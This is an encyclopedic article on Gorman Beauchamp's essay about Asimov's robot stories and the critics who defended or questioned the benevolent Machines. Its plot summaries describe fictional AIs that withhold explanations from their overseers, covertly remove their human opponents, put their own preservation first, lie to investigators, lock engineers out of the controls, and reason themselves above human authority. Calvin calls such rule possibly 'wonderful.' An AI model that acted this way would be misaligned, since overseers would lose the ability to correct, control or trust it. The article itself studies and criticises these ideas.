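# Gorman Beauchamp's "The Frankenstein Complex and Asimov's Robots" (1980) and the dispute over Asimov's benevolent Machines

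## Asimov's promise of safe robots and the story of the Machines

*The Frankenstein Complex and Asimov's Robots* is an essay by the literary critic Gorman Beauchamp about the robot stories of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992). Asimov wrote the stories to show that people have no good reason to fear intelligent machines. Beauchamp (1980) argued that the stories strengthen this fear instead, because they end with kindly computers ruling people who can no longer choose for themselves. The essay appeared in *Mosaic*, a journal for the interdisciplinary study of literature (volume 13, numbers 3–4, Spring–Summer 1980, pages 83–94).

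Beauchamp is an associate professor emeritus of humanities at the University of Michigan and has written a book on Jack London, according to the author's note to his later essay *Acting White in Black Literature*. Before writing about Asimov, he studied dystopias, fiction about societies gone wrong. In 1977 he published an essay, *Cultural Primitivism as Norm in the Dystopian Novel*, and compiled a bibliography of criticism, *Themes and Uses of Fictional Utopias*, for the journal *Science Fiction Studies*. In 1983 he published *Zamiatin's We*, an essay on an early Russian dystopian novel.

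### The fear and Asimov's answer to it

"Frankenstein complex" is Asimov's name for the fear that an artificial being will turn on its makers. SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster* entry traces the term to his story "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947). Asimov considered the fear irrational. He elsewhere defined the complex as "the unreasoning human fear of robots," a phrase that Aberystwyth University quotes on a page about the fear of technology.

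Asimov (1964) explained where the fear came from in the introduction to a later collection, *The Rest of the Robots*. He began with Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a young student of anatomy assembles a being and brings it to life. The creature finds no place among people and kills those its maker loves. A century later, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot," set a similar plot in a factory. Old Rossum tries to make human beings by chemistry and fails. His nephew, an engineer, removes everything from the design that does not help with work, and the firm sells the resulting robots as workers. The robots rebel and exterminate mankind.

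Asimov thought that belief in progress had pushed the old fear aside for much of the nineteenth century, and that the First World War, with its aircraft and poison gas, had brought it back. When he began reading science fiction in the 1930s, robots were destroying their creators in one story after another, which bored him.

This simplifies Shelley's novel. Her creature is gentle at first and turns violent only after its maker abandons it and everyone else recoils from it. Beauchamp acknowledged this in an endnote but kept the popular version because, he said, it was the one Asimov had in mind. Asimov also exaggerated how much of a pioneer he was. SF Encyclopedia calls his account "a trifle disingenuous," since Eando Binder's story "I, Robot" (1939) and several earlier stories already had sympathetic robots. Asimov's first robot collection has the same title as Binder's story.

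Asimov answered the Frankenstein plot with an argument from ordinary engineering. He granted that knowledge has its dangers, but argued that people respond to dangerous tools by making them safer rather than giving them up. They put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, and they insulate electric wiring. To him a robot was "simply another artifact," and if its makers could build something that imitates human thought, they could also design that thought and put safeguards into it. "The safety may not be perfect (what is?)," he wrote, but it would be as complete as people could make it. He ruled out the robot that turns "stupidly" on its creator so that the author can punish a scientist for his pride, and described his own robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers."

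This quarrel appears in the stories too. Asimov opened *I, Robot* (1950) with "Robbie," in which a mother wants to get rid of her daughter's robot nursemaid. She says it has no soul and that "some little jigger" might come loose and send it berserk. Her husband answers on engineering grounds that the robot would stop working completely long before anything could alter the rule against harming people, and that a man from the manufacturer overhauls it twice a year.

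That rule is the first of the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov set out together for the first time in "Runaround" (1942). In substance they are these:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying them would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself from being destroyed, provided that this breaks neither of the other two.

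The ranking of the Laws matters as much as their content. In "Runaround" two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous site, and it does not come back. The Second Law requires it to follow the order, but the Third requires it to avoid the danger, so it wanders about as if drunk. The engineers break the deadlock by putting their own lives at risk, which invokes the First Law and overrides the other two.

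### The world of the Machines

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the last story in *I, Robot* and the main basis for Beauchamp's case. ("Evitable" is a rare word for "avoidable.") It is set in 2052, when a single federation governs the Earth. Its head, World Co-ordinator Stephen Byerley, invites Susan Calvin to his study for advice. Calvin, now almost seventy, is the robopsychologist at U.S. Robots, where she interprets robots' behavior in light of the Three Laws. In the preceding story, a political opponent accused Byerley of being a robot. Calvin thinks he was one, but nobody ever proved it.

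Four great computers, the Machines, direct the world economy, one for each of the planet's four Regions. They have no bodies or personalities, but they count as robots under the First Law. Under their direction, unemployment and shortages have disappeared. Factory ownership no longer matters much, because any owner would run the factory as the Machine advised. Byerley insists that nobody forces people to follow the advice, and that they follow it because they know it is the wisest course.

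He values this mainly as a cure for war. For centuries, he tells Calvin, Europe fought over which dynasty or church would rule and which empire would hold which colonies. Only force seemed able to settle these questions, but it never did. Each one faded when economic and social conditions changed, and another took its place. In the twentieth century the quarrel was over economic systems, and atomic weapons meant that mankind might not survive until it faded. Robots and space travel came in time to make it pointless. The Machines are there to keep the new robot economy from producing another quarrel, so war may come back if they fail.

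The Machines seem to be failing, though only slightly. World Steel has produced twenty thousand long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have produced too little since spring, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin in China has laid men off. None of these problems is serious in itself, but Vincent Silver, the research director of U.S. Robots, says that the Machines correct themselves and cannot be in error. He also says that no human could check them, because engineers designed them in ten steps, using one artificial brain at each step to calculate a more complicated one.

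Byerley then had the steel problem put to the Machine, with its original data, its own answer and the actual result. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver could think of two reasons. The Machine might lack data, which he thought unlikely, or the First Law might prevent it from answering if the data implied that it could harm a human being.

### Byerley's inquiry

Byerley reasons that if the Machines cannot err, somebody must be feeding them false data. He tours the four Regions and questions the official in charge of each.

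In Shanghai, capital of the Eastern Region, Ching Hso-lin cheerfully calls his post largely a sinecure, since the Machine does the work. He blames the Tientsin layoffs on the difficulty of feeding 1.7 billion people on about two thousand strains of yeast whose popularity comes and goes. He says waste is still below a tenth of one percent of turnover, but Byerley points out that it was nearer a thousandth of one percent in the Machine's first years. Ching also mentions the "curious instance" of Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant. His plant went into receivership after the Machine permitted a competitor with a more efficient process to set up in the same city. Ching is surprised that the Machine never warned Vrasayana to modernize or merge. Vrasayana now works as an engineer in the rival plant, with less responsibility and lower pay.

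The Tropic Region covers most of Africa and South America, along with Mexico. Its official, Lincoln Ngoma, regards the Machine as a labor-saving device that his people could do without. When asked about the Mexican Canal, he first blames a shortage of workers, saying the Machine's forecast of available labor "was a little off." Then he remembers Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge.

The canal had been on schedule until six months before, when a cave-in killed nobody but made a mess and caused a scandal. Officials ran Villafranca's original data and assumptions through the Machine again and got different answers from the ones he had used, which, as Ngoma recalls, had left out the effect of heavy rain on the contours of the cut. Villafranca protested that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. His superiors gave him some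 benefit of the doubt and offered him a subordinate post, because overlooking a mistake altogether would be "bad for discipline." He refused it and quit. Ngoma does not believe him at all. He thinks Villafranca was unlikely to blame himself, and points out that he used to attend the annual conference of the Society for Humanity, a group that accuses the Machines of destroying human initiative.

Madame Szegeczowska, in Geneva, governs a Europe that is content to be an economic appendage of the North. A Northern company, Consolidated Cinnabar, controls the Almaden mines, and she doubts that its directors consulted the Machine, despite what they told her. The company is now selling out to a group of Spaniards, whom she trusts to follow the Machine better.

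The last interview, in Ottawa, refutes Byerley's theory. Hiram Mackenzie of the Northern Region explains that the Machine checks every new figure against all the data it already has. If someone told it that the average July temperature in Iowa was 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would refuse to answer. To deceive it, a saboteur would have to invent a whole body of data that was self-consistent and only subtly wrong, which is practically beyond human ability. Still, Mackenzie says the Machine "is only a tool after all." It cannot replace the buyers who grade cotton by feel, since nobody knows exactly what they are feeling for.

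Back in New York, Byerley concludes that since the data and the answers are right, people must be ignoring the answers. He thinks they are members of the Society for Humanity, a small group that includes heads of factories and directors of industry who hate being what they call "the Machine's office-boy." Villafranca, Vrasayana, five directors of World Steel and at least one of the men involved at Consolidated Cinnabar all belong to it. When Calvin remarks that these men have all done badly, Byerley replies that this is natural, because they disobeyed the best available advice. He says they did so in the hope of destroying public faith in the Machines and seizing power in the confusion.

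He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post, and make all future executives and technicians sign an oath that they do not belong to it. He concedes that this will involve "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties."

### Calvin's explanation

Calvin tells him that the plan will fail and bring him constant trouble, because he has overlooked how the Machine corrects for disobedience. Whenever an executive departs from its instructions, the Machine adds the departure to the data for its next problem and learns how far and in which direction that executive tends to stray. It can then adjust its next answer to compensate. If a director always produced a tenth more steel than he was told to, for example, the Machine would give him a correspondingly lower figure, and he would produce the right amount by disobeying it. Calvin reasons that if disobedience cannot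 throw the economy off, the Society is not causing the errors and the Machines are making them on purpose.

Calvin's reason is a change in the First Law. An ordinary robot serves particular people, but the Machines serve everyone, so she says they follow a wider rule: "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." (Asimov later called a similar rule the Zeroth Law and ranked it above the other three.) Byerley reluctantly agrees that economic dislocation harms humanity most, and that its most likely future cause would be the destruction of the Machines. Calvin concludes that the Machines' first care is to preserve themselves "for us," and that they are therefore easing their enemies out of positions of influence, with as little damage as possible. Vrasayana still earns a living, Villafranca has lost only his place at the head of the canal project, and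 the World Steel directors' hold on the industry is slipping, or soon will be. If she is right, Villafranca may have told the truth about the first answer, though she does not say so.

She calls all this a guess, "based on a lifetime's experience with robots," and explains why it has to remain one. The Machine declined to give an explanation, without denying that there was one. Learning that it was managing their future might make people unhappy and hurt their pride, and the Machine must not make them unhappy. They also cannot know where it is taking them. The best future for humanity might be a pastoral society with fewer people, one great city, or a caste system, and people would resist the change if they saw it coming, because they like what they are used to.

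Byerley says this means the Society for Humanity is right and mankind has lost its say in its own future. "It never had any, really," Calvin answers. She says climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood had always determined mankind's future, and the Machines now understand those forces. Byerley calls this horrible. Calvin says it may be wonderful, because from now on all conflicts can be avoided and only the Machines are inevitable.

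## Beauchamp's argument that the stories justify the fear

Beauchamp sided with Byerley and read the stories as dystopian. He argued that *I, Robot*, "whether intentionally or not," strengthens the Frankenstein complex because it depicts a fate for mankind that is subtler, and therefore more frightening, than anything in Shelley or Čapek.

Beauchamp had in mind a wider fear than that of being killed by a robot. He traced it through works such as *R.U.R.*, E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) and Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1926), and thought it had grown as people came to rely more on machines. To him, the robot stands for modern technology as a whole, which takes on a will and purpose of its own, independent of human interests and opposed to them. Because a machine can fit that description without hating anybody, Beauchamp could apply it to robots that Asimov had designed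 to be harmless.

### Why a machine would need a First Law

Asimov had compared a robot's safeguards to the insulation on a wire. Beauchamp found the comparison strange because the Three Laws are moral commands, which make sense only for a being that can choose what to do. If a robot is merely a machine, it will only carry out its program, so its makers need only leave harmful actions out of the program, and a general law against harming people would be unnecessary.

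Beauchamp also argued that a law forbidding robots to injure human beings suggests that robots would otherwise be inclined to do so. People need commandments against theft and adultery because they do not refrain from these things by instinct, whereas nobody needs a commandment to keep breathing or to eat when hungry.

So either the First Law is unnecessary or the robots have wills of their own. Beauchamp thought Asimov had settled the question himself in "Little Lost Robot."

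Asimov set that story on Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids, where physicists sometimes have to work briefly in gamma radiation. The dose does them no harm, but ordinary robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the stronger fields destroy the robots' brains. The government has therefore insisted that U.S. Robots build a few robots, called Nestors, with only half of the First Law. They may not harm a human being, but they need not prevent harm. An exasperated physicist insults a Nestor at length and tells it to go lose itself. It takes the order literally and hides among sixty-two normal robots of the same model. When Calvin questions all sixty-three, it lies to her.

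Calvin wants the company to destroy all of them. Peter Bogert, the company's mathematician, thinks she is making too much of a small change to the Law. She tells him that all normal life resents domination, and resents it more when the master is inferior. A robot, she argues, is physically and to some extent mentally superior to a human. "What makes him slavish, then?" she asks. "Only the First Law!" Without it, she says, a robot would kill the first person who tried to give it an order.

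Beauchamp found this an amazing explanation from a writer who wanted to calm people's fear of robots. Calvin, whom he took to be Asimov's spokeswoman throughout the book, counts robots as "normal life." She also says they feel resentment "subconsciously," which means these machines somehow have a subconscious. On her account, obedience goes against their nature and only the First Law keeps their resentment from ending in murder, so the Law is plainly not superfluous. Beauchamp concluded that the robots cannot be the programmed machines Asimov claimed they were. They have wills, instincts and emotions, and apart from the First Law they are not very different from Čapek's.

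"Little Lost Robot" contains more support for Beauchamp's argument than he used. Bogert, one of the robots' designers, replies to Calvin by accusing her of a Frankenstein complex, but grants that it has "a certain justification," which is why the First Law exists. Calvin then explains how a Nestor could kill a man without breaking the half of the Law it still has. It could drop a heavy weight above him, knowing that it was quick enough to snatch the weight away, and then do nothing. According to Shmoop's *I, Robot "Little Lost Robot" Summary*, the runaway tries to attack Calvin when she identifies it, but what remains of the First Law stops it.

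### Robots that outrun their design

The Nestors were specially made with a weakened Law, but the robots in Beauchamp's other examples have the Three Laws in full and still do things nobody designed them to do.

The mildest case is Herbie, a robot in "Liar!" that can read minds because of an accident in its assembly that the company's experts cannot trace. Beauchamp mentioned it only to show that engineers may not understand what they have built.

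Cutie (QT-1), the robot in "Reason," troubled Beauchamp more. U.S. Robots designed it to run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth and other planets. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, assemble it on the station and tell it so, but Cutie does not believe them. It starts from its one certainty, that it exists because it thinks. It argues that no being can create another superior to itself, and that people cannot have created it because they are soft, need food and regularly lose consciousness, while it is made of strong metal and is always conscious. Its creator must be more powerful than it is, and everyone on the station, robot or human, serves the Energy Converter, so Cutie concludes that the Converter is its creator and calls it the Master. It decides that the Master first made humans, the lowest and easiest type, then gradually replaced them with robots, and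 finally made Cutie to take over from the last humans.

Powell and Donovan cannot argue Cutie out of this belief. When they assemble another robot in front of it, it answers that they have only joined parts that the Master made. The other robots on the station convert and stop taking orders from people. After Donovan spits at one of the Converter's tubes, Cutie bars both men from the control room and posts guards at their door. Then an electron storm arrives, during which the smallest wobble in the beam could burn hundreds of square miles of Earth. Cutie holds the beam almost perfectly steady but does not know that it has saved anyone. It says it merely kept the dials level, as the Master wished.

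Cutie has disobeyed repeated orders, so Asimov has Powell reconcile the story with the Second Law. Powell reasons that a steady beam protects people, so Cutie is obeying the First Law "whether he knows it or not." In Powell's account, Cutie knows that it can do the work better than the humans can, so it has to keep them away from the controls, and the First Law overrides the Second. Beauchamp called this specious. Cutie thinks Earth and its inhabitants are an illusion, so it cannot be disobeying orders for their sake. It serves the Master, and what the Master wants happens to be what people need. Beauchamp quoted Thomas Becket in T. S. Eliot's play, who says that doing the right deed for the wrong reason is the greatest treason.

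Cutie's good behavior gives people reason to trust other robots with the First Law only if that law, and not coincidence, produced it. Beauchamp argued that once robots can reason their way to purposes of their own, it hardly matters that this one arrived at a harmless purpose, because another may not. Donovan raises nearly the same objection in the story when he asks how he and Powell can trust Cutie with the station if it does not believe in Earth. Powell replies that its beliefs make no difference as long as it can do the job. He even suggests bringing in new robots to learn the cult from Cutie before they go to other stations.

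Beauchamp found a harmful purpose in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). In his 1982 collection *The Complete Robot*, Asimov himself called it "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story," his label for the kind of tale he had disliked as a young reader.

The story takes place more than a century after Calvin's death. The law keeps robots off Earth, and U.S. Robots is close to ruin. Part of the difficulty is the Second Law, because robots in space take orders from experts, but on Earth they would also have to deal with children, fools and criminals. The research director, Keith Harriman, has therefore developed robots that can judge how far a person deserves to be obeyed. He asks the latest, George Ten, how to overcome the public's distrust. He has left its brain open-ended so that it may find an answer that would not occur to a human.

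George Ten talks the problem over with its predecessor, George Nine, and the answer is to build robot birds, bees and worms. These would be too simple to need the Three Laws, and they would help to manage the natural environment. People who had grown used to them would eventually accept robots in human shape. The government is delighted with the idea. Harriman puts the two Georges in storage, where they spend a month working out in whispers what their own design implies. Asimov has them reason roughly as follows:

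1. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings. When orders conflict, the robot must decide which human being is fittest to give them.
2. Fitness depends on mind, character and knowledge. The Georges' brains require them to disregard bodily shape.
3. George Nine judges George Ten the fittest of all the reasoning individuals it has met, and George Ten thinks the same of George Nine.
4. The two of them are therefore human beings within the meaning of the Three Laws, and they take priority over the others.
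5. Where the two groups' interests conflict, robots must obey and protect the Georges and their kind, and may neither obey nor protect ordinary people.

The closing lines show that the Georges had this outcome in mind whenever they advised Harriman. The engineers taught them to rank people, and without malfunctioning they ranked themselves highest. Beauchamp saw this as a complete inversion of the Three Laws, which now protect robots from human beings. Cutie's theory that robots are the higher type has come true, and Beauchamp pointed out that Calvin says much the same at the beginning of *I, Robot*, where she calls robots "a cleaner, better breed than we are."

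Asimov's label confirms Beauchamp's reading of this story. It also makes the story weaker evidence that Asimov supported the fear unintentionally, since he evidently knew what he had written. But Beauchamp's argument did not depend on this story. He thought the last two stories of *I, Robot*, from about 25 years earlier, already led to the same conclusion.

### Rule by kindly machines

In "Evidence," the earlier of the two, Byerley is a lawyer running for mayor. His opponent claims that a car accident crippled the real Byerley, who then built a robot to take his place. At one of Byerley's speeches, a heckler dares the candidate to hit him, which a robot should be unable to do. Byerley knocks him down, Calvin declares Byerley human, and he wins the election. Calvin later tells him that a robot may strike a man in one case, when the man is another robot.

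Beauchamp was struck by how little this possibility bothers Calvin. She tells Byerley that a robot would make the best civil executive possible, because the Laws would make it incapable of tyranny, corruption, stupidity or prejudice. Beauchamp thought Asimov was preparing his readers to welcome the Machines in the next story.

Beauchamp granted that the Machines bring peace and plenty. He objected that they have become rulers whom no human can influence or control, which Asimov reveals only gradually as the detective plot unfolds. He saw the change in the First Law as the turning point, where "the robotic tail has come to wag the human dog." Self-preservation came last among an ordinary robot's duties, but it comes first under the version of the law that protects humanity as a whole.

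In Beauchamp's view, the new version of the Law cancelled the old one, though he knew that someone might call it an innocent extension because protecting everybody includes protecting each person. The original Law counts injury to any person against an action, whereas the humanity version lets the robots decide when the injury is justified. Beauchamp also distrusted anyone who acts on behalf of an abstraction such as humanity. He wrote that people in earlier centuries had defended the Faith mostly by slaughter and torture, and that in his own century the cause of Humanity had more often than not licensed enormities of every kind.

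Nobody in "The Evitable Conflict" suffers anything like that. The Machines' enemies lose jobs and influence, so the charge concerns what the new rule allows rather than what the Machines have done with it. Calvin's remark that the best future might be a caste system lends the charge some support, since the lowest caste would have no grounds for complaint under the humanity version of the First Law.

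Beauchamp compared the way the Machines change the rule to George Orwell's *Animal Farm*. The animals' creed is that all animals are equal, until the pigs amend it by night to say that some are more equal than others. The Machines likewise reinterpret, on their own authority, a law that was supposed to restrain them. But Orwell knew he was describing a betrayal and spelled out where it led. Beauchamp inferred from the 1964 introduction that Asimov had missed the irony, because Asimov could not imagine his robots as anything but benevolent.

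Beauchamp had ruled out benevolence as a defense at the start of the essay. "Benevolence, like necessity, is the mother of tyranny," he wrote. Dystopian fiction, his own field, is full of kindly rulers. The Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* takes away people's freedom because he believes it makes them unhappy. The Well-Doer in Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We* and Mustapha Mond in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* guarantee contentment and abolish individuality. The computers in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* and Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* are benevolent too, but they enslave everyone.

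If well-meaning rulers can run a tyranny, then the Machines could be tyrants despite their good intentions. For Beauchamp, the right question was whether people are still free. He thought they were not, because nobody can hold the Machines to account and even disobeying them has no effect.

This test assumes that freedom is worth more than the comfort people might gain by giving it up. Beauchamp did not argue for that assumption, and he was writing for readers who already held it. He said that readers "in the liberal humanistic tradition," who are committed to democracy and self-determination, must side with the Society for Humanity. Byerley describes its members as men who feel "strong enough to decide for themselves," and Beauchamp could imagine a rebel hero among them, like D-503 in *We* or Paul Proteus in *Player Piano*. But a reader who cares most about ending war and want, as he thought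 Calvin did, could accept all of Beauchamp's description of the Machines and still prefer them.

Beauchamp also considered benevolent machines a more serious threat than murderous ones. Huxley had claimed that *Brave New World* forecast totalitarianism better than Orwell's *1984* because seduction would work better than terror, and Beauchamp thought he was probably right. He dismissed Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream," in which a computer tortures the last humans out of hatred, as "Computer Gothic, nothing more." Asimov's Machines frightened him more because he found them more believable.

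### The dying fire

Asimov had meant the stories to show that the fear was unjustified. Beauchamp answered with D. H. Lawrence's advice to trust the tale and not the artist. He also borrowed Zamyatin's idea that every fictional utopia carries a plus or a minus sign. Beauchamp wrote that Asimov seems to put a plus sign in front of the world of the Machines, but that it affects the reader as a minus.

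Beauchamp went further and suspected that Asimov had felt the loss too, "at whatever level of consciousness." His evidence is the single sentence Asimov adds after Calvin's closing praise of the Machines, in which the fire in the study goes out, leaving "only a curl of smoke." Beauchamp called Calvin's speech "orthodox Calvinism (Susan-style)" and took it to be the book's official message, but he read the sentence about the fire as an elegy. Fire was Prometheus's gift to mankind, so he took its going out to mean that man's time as the dominant species is over, and he thought it appropriate that the story ends "dark and cold."

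Asimov prepared the image of the fire more carefully than Beauchamp mentioned. He opens the story with the fireplace and calls it "thoroughly domesticated." It has no practical use, it burns behind quartz, and one button lights it and clears away the old ashes, but "the fire itself was real." After Byerley's tour of the Regions, Asimov writes that Byerley's mood matched the sinking flame. These details make it hard to dismiss the final sentence as decoration, but they also allow a more modest interpretation, in which the fire reflects only Byerley's worried mood.

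Beauchamp closed by listing the stories he thought had brought Frankenstein up to date: "Reason," "That Thou Art Mindful of Him," "The Evitable Conflict" and the more openly dystopian "The Life and Times of Multivac." He wrote that they have electronic hardware in place of Gothic horror but are no less menacing, and that "there is little to choose" between Shelley's monster and Asimov's machines.

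Beauchamp admitted in his endnote that the monster in that comparison is the simplified, popular version. The simplification does not affect his verdict, which requires only that a creation escape its maker's control. Shelley's creature does that in the novel too.

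## Warrick's benign reading and other critics on robot rule

Beauchamp presented his essay as a dissent from a "generally received view," and he chose the critic Patricia Warrick to represent it. In a 1977 essay on images of machines and people in science fiction, Warrick had cited *I, Robot* as the model case of robots "who are benign in their attitude toward humans." In the received view, as Beauchamp described it, Asimov evokes the fear of Frankenstein's monster only to dispel it. People fear the robots at first, but the robots turn out to be their salvation, and society learns to see its fear as a kind of paranoia.

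The phrase Beauchamp quoted from Warrick contradicts only part of his case. It describes the robots' attitude. Beauchamp disputed that description when he took Calvin's words in "Little Lost Robot" to mean that Asimov's robots in general resent people by instinct. But he agreed that the Machines mean well, and denied only that their good intentions make them safe.

### Warrick's defense of Asimov

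Warrick (1925–2023) was an American academic who wrote mostly about people and their intelligent machines, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Warrick, Patricia S* entry. In 1977 she wrote a second essay, "Ethical Evolving Artificial Intelligence," for a volume of criticism on Asimov. She called him "one of the most creative and ethical thinkers of his time" and said that no other science fiction writer had kept as consistently to one vision or grounded it as consistently in sound science and logic.

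David Samuelson (1978) reviewed the volume for *Science Fiction Studies* in *Books in Review*. He wrote that Warrick traced the evolution of artificial intelligence through Asimov's stories to defend the superiority of man to machine and to advocate "ethical technology."

Warrick's reading differs from Asimov's own defense. Asimov had called a robot "simply another artifact," and Beauchamp countered by showing that the robots have wills. Warrick has no need to deny this, because she thinks that artificial intelligence can evolve and be ethical. Beauchamp's argument about the First Law therefore weakens Asimov's introduction more than it weakens her reading. His argument about freedom still applies to her, because an ethical machine could rule people as completely as a wicked one.

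Samuelson doubted that the stories could carry so much meaning. He found Warrick's high seriousness easier to accept in an essay than in robot stories "that range from jokes to bathos." Another contributor, Joseph Patrouch, thought Asimov did not take himself seriously enough as a science fiction writer and, in Samuelson's summary, wasted himself on puzzles. In an afterword to the volume, Asimov disclaimed any "deep meanings," though Samuelson thought the denial was too insistent to be convincing.

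Beauchamp also read a great deal into these puzzle stories, but he had an answer to the objection that Asimov was only playing. He trusted the tale over the artist, so it did not matter to him whether Asimov had intended the meaning he found. The objection is harder for Warrick to answer, because she was praising Asimov as a thinker.

### Three kinds of world

Warrick's book *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* grew out of her doctoral thesis. MIT Press published it in March 1980, at about the same time as Beauchamp's essay. (Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.) She examined more than 200 stories and novels from 1930 to 1977, treated the imagined world of each as a system, and sorted the systems into three kinds:

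- An **isolated system** is a small, artificially limited world, with one or two characters and a single well-defined problem. Early, experimental stories tend to be of this kind.
- A **closed system** is a static society in which everything is determined. Most modern examples are dystopias.
- An **open system** is a world that is still developing and that exploration and new knowledge transform in the course of the story. People and machines can live together peacefully in it.

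Warrick seems to have thought open systems made for the best fiction and closed ones for the worst. According to the publisher's abstract, reproduced in xirdalium's *cybernetic science fiction*, she ended by condemning the pessimism and poor science of much writing since the Second World War. The chapter list on AuthorWars' *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* page puts dystopian literature under closed systems, with a section headed "Who Controls a Totalitarian World?"

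Warrick and Beauchamp disagreed about dystopian fiction as well as about Asimov. Beauchamp treated its kindly tyrants as a warning that readers should apply to the Machines, while Warrick thought many recent writers were too gloomy and knew too little science. Her complaint could cover two of the novels he relied on, *Player Piano* and *This Perfect Day*, but not *We* or *Brave New World*, which predate the Second World War. And a novelist who misunderstands computers can still describe life under a benevolent ruler accurately.

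Warrick credited Asimov with developing the genre, and most of his robot stories match her description of an isolated system. "Runaround," for example, has two engineers, one robot and one puzzle. "The Evitable Conflict" is harder to classify because it covers the whole planet. Calvin thinks the Machines may transform society, so their world need not be static. But only the Machines can affect the direction of change, which brings the story close to a closed system. Warrick's scheme cannot settle the dispute with Beauchamp because it classifies worlds by whether they can change, and he was asking who decides on the change.

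Asimov said that the book set "a new high standard" for discussion of the field. He and Warrick later edited the anthology *Machines That Think* (1984) with Martin H. Greenberg and included "The Evitable Conflict" in it. In their collection *Cybernetic Imaginations*, Fryers and Harmes (2026) called her book a landmark, and Emilio Gianotti's chapter on Asimov's plots returns to her way of classifying them.

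Other critics shared the benign reading. Abrahm and Kenter (1978), in *Tik-Tok and the Three Laws of Robotics*, argued that L. Frank Baum's clockwork man in the Oz books had obeyed the Three Laws decades before Asimov wrote them. They said that many artificial beings in earlier fiction turned on their makers, but Tik-Tok could not have killed his "even if he wanted to." This means the makers are safe, but it also gives Beauchamp some support, since it allows that a robot might want to kill them.

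The anthropologist Morton Klass credited Asimov with establishing the idea of the robot as human helper. In *The Artificial Alien* (1983), Klass wrote that mid-century science fiction repeatedly portrayed the robot as the "permanent and perpetual servant of humans." Robbie the nursemaid fits this description well, but the Machines do not, because they decide which of their supposed masters will keep their posts.

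### "With Folded Hands" and the planned economy

Beauchamp turned to Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) to show where kindly rule might lead. Williamson's robots, the humanoids, have a single Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." They offer to serve people for life in return for all their property, and most owners accept. The protagonist, a businessman, refuses and goes bankrupt, and a bank that the humanoids now run seizes his assets.

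The humanoids will not let his wife cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. She may not drive in the country, because human drivers sometimes have accidents, and she may not read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. When people find this protection unbearable, the humanoids perform brain surgery that removes both the wish to rebel and the memory of it. Dr. Sledge, who created the humanoids, now regrets it. He says that in "utter futility" he has found something worse than war, crime, want and death.

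The novelist Robert Sawyer, writing in *Science* ("Robot Ethics," 2007), called the result "a totalitarian society." Beauchamp wrote that Williamson's story could almost be said to take up where *I, Robot* stops, although it was published three years before "The Evitable Conflict." He thought Sledge saw past the "shallow materialism" of Calvin, for whom peace and plenty were reason enough to accept rule by robot.

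Unlike the humanoids, Asimov's Machines forbid nothing, and people in their world still have work to do. But both treat human discontent as a harm they must prevent. The humanoids remove it by brain surgery, while the Machines, if Calvin is right, withhold the knowledge that would cause it.

William Stoddard's *Perfect Servants* (2006) made the same comparison a quarter of a century later, without mentioning Beauchamp. Stoddard was struck that such similar rules produce such different worlds. Both sets of rules lead to self-preservation, although the Prime Directive does not mention it. The humanoids protect themselves because otherwise they could not serve anybody, and Calvin gives the same reason for the Machines' putting their own preservation first.

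Stoddard attributed the difference to politics. In the first half of the twentieth century, governments became more involved in daily life, from the totalitarian states of Germany and the Soviet Union to the much milder New Deal in the United States. American liberals saw government agencies as obedient servants of the voters, while conservatives believed that regulators were destroying competitive markets in the name of public welfare. Stoddard thought that Asimov's robots matched the liberals' picture of the state and that Williamson's humanoids matched the conservatives' picture.

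Stoddard found this nearly explicit in both stories. The humanoids take over every business and merge them all into one enterprise, as the state does in the classical socialist program. In "The Evitable Conflict," the Machines plan the economy better than people could. The opponents of this planning are rich men who want economic freedom, and Stoddard said the story in effect defines them as parasites, "to be humanely neutralized." He saw the Machines as more than a symbol of socialist government, because their computing power would make such a government work.

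Some of Stoddard's evidence is weaker. He pointed out that the Society for Humanity is based mainly in the Northern Region, which includes the countries with the strongest tradition of economic freedom. But on his own account, the region also includes the Soviet Union. Byerley thinks robots have made the old quarrel over economic systems pointless, so he would hardly call the Machines a victory for one side. Still, Stoddard's main point does not depend on this geography, because the story does show central planning succeeding and the people who resist it losing their positions.

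Stoddard and Beauchamp agree about what the Machines do but differ over whether Asimov knew what he was describing. Beauchamp thought Asimov had missed the irony of his own story, whereas Stoddard thought Asimov was presenting a planned society that he found desirable. They also differ about the Society for Humanity. Beauchamp said that liberal readers must side with it, but if Stoddard is right, Asimov gave them little encouragement to do so. Stoddard himself did not sympathize with the planners, since he wrote of "the insupportable costs of social democracy."

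### Human guardians

Beauchamp treated the loss of freedom as something machines do to people. Jari Käkelä found the same kind of rule throughout Asimov's fiction, often with people as the rulers. He defended his dissertation on Asimov at the University of Helsinki in 2016, and the summary he published the next year cites neither Beauchamp nor Warrick.

Käkelä (2017), in *Lectio praecursoria*, called this rule "guardianship," meaning the constant management of mankind's course by enlightened heroes or other entities who take power over the masses. He studied the robot stories together with the *Foundation* series, in which a community of scientists tries to build a new galactic empire as the old one falls. Asimov's leaders use their understanding of history to steer society, and in a crisis they make backroom deals and bypass democratic procedure. Käkelä compared them to the lone gunman of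 the western, who takes justice into his own hands to defend the townspeople but begins to look like a tyrant if he stays to run the town instead of riding away.

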